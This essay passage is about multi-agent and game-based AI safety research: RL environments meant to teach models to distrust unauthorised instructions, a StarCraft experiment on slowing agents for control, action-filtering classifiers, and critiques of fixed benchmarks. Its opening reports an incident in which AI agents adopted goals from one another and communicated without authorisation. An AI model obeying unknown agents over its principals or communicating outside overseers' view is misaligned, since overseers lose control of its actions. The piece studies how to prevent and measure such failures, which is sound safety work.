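OpenAI says four patterns of misbehaviour contributed to the Hugging Face incident, one of which was agents adopting goals from one another. The company says it is building RL environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other environments will train models to keep to their original task and permissions when they encounter new tools, exposed credentials or persuasive agents.

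Researchers can do this work only on language models. A small network in a grid world can't read a message supposedly sent by a supervisor, so it can't learn to treat the message as possibly fake. But designing these environments is a multi-agent problem, and older research is relevant to several parts of it.

OpenAI still wants its agents to cooperate when they share a task, so it can't simply reward them for ignoring each other. Suppose nine in ten messages from other agents are legitimate, and following one of those earns 1 while following an unauthorised one loses 10. An agent that follows every message averages −0.1 per message, one that ignores every message gets 0, and one that can tell them apart averages 0.9. A model that can't yet tell them apart does better by ignoring them all, and training may never move it off that strategy. A smaller penalty at the start would keep the model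 following messages while it learned to tell them apart.

The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the incident, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An environment with only tasks that a model can finish alone would therefore leave out the situation in which agents were most inclined to listen to other agents they didn't know.

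The obvious way to check the result is to test the model with partners it did not meet in training, as Melting Pot does. If the same scripted troublemakers appear in training and in the test, the model may learn to recognise their particular messages. Some Go programs had a similar problem when they learned to resist one attack and then lost to the next. A better test would use other companies' models as peers, or a separate model trained to persuade. OpenAI should also check what else models learn in the new environments, because it believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of multi-agent training.

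### Alignment experiments inside games

Some researchers use games to test safety ideas. In *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, a 2024 forum post, Lester Leong tested whether slowing an AI system down could make it easier to control. The idea is that an AI that reasons as well as before, but takes ten times as long, gives people time to notice and respond. Leong varied the speed of language-model agents playing StarCraft II against the game's built-in opponent, using a framework that turns the game into text.

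A commenter objected that part of the resulting drop in performance was misleading because the models had never learned to play at a speed disadvantage. A good slow player would rely on broad strategy instead of quick control of individual units. The slowed agents may therefore have been weaker than they needed to be, which would make slowing look safer than it is. Leong replied that this may be true of models that answer in a single step, but that future reasoning models might work out that they were too slow and change their strategy. That is a fair prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if stronger models adapt better, slowing them down will control them less than the experiment suggests.

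StarCraft gave Leong a clear result for each game and strategies that people can judge. It also brought difficulties unrelated to the question. The framework didn't log the built-in opponent's actions in enough detail to compare the two sides' rates of play, and it couldn't run two agents against each other in real time. Leong also proposed a more direct experiment, in which a weaker but faster model supervises a stronger, slower one on a task that the weaker model couldn't supervise if both ran at the same speed. Researchers can run that experiment on ordinary programming tasks, without a game.

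Games make more sense when the safety method needs a fixed list of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) studies agents that play text adventures in which some choices are unethical or power-seeking. Separate classifiers estimate which choices have those attributes, and a program uses the estimates to steer the agent away from them during play, without retraining it. The paper reports that this reduced unethical behaviour across a variety of games and several kinds of violation. Checking every option is easy when the game offers a short menu, but an agent that can write any command has no such menu. This result is therefore less likely to carry over than the general idea of having a second model check each proposed action.

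### Record scores on fixed games

The pursuit of higher scores on the same few games has lost most of its justification as safety research. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of 75 papers on multi-agent RL, half of which tested their methods in only one environment and another 30 per cent in only two. A method can do well in such tests because its designers have tuned it to one game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also warns that agents which overfit to familiar partners can be extremely brittle. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of small battles, has so little randomness that agents don't need complex policies to win.

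Defenders reply that fixed benchmarks have produced methods that proved useful elsewhere. Rutherford and colleagues point out that Go and chess drove the development of MuZero, and that the StarCraft battles led to QMIX, a widely used algorithm for training teams. A shared benchmark also lets research groups compare their results, which is hard when each one invents its own game. To broaden testing, Rutherford and colleagues propose reducing the computation it requires so that every paper can cover many worlds.

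This is a good defence of benchmarks as a way to improve learning algorithms, but it gives much less support to the claim that a new record makes anyone safer. Language models get their gains from simple variants of the policy gradient, so a better algorithm for StarCraft battles may never be used to train them. Such an algorithm could matter more if companies such as Ineffable Intelligence succeed in training powerful agents without human data. Researchers would then want to know how those agents treat unfamiliar partners and whether a determined opponent can beat them, as one beat KataGo. They couldn't learn either from a high score on a fixed game.
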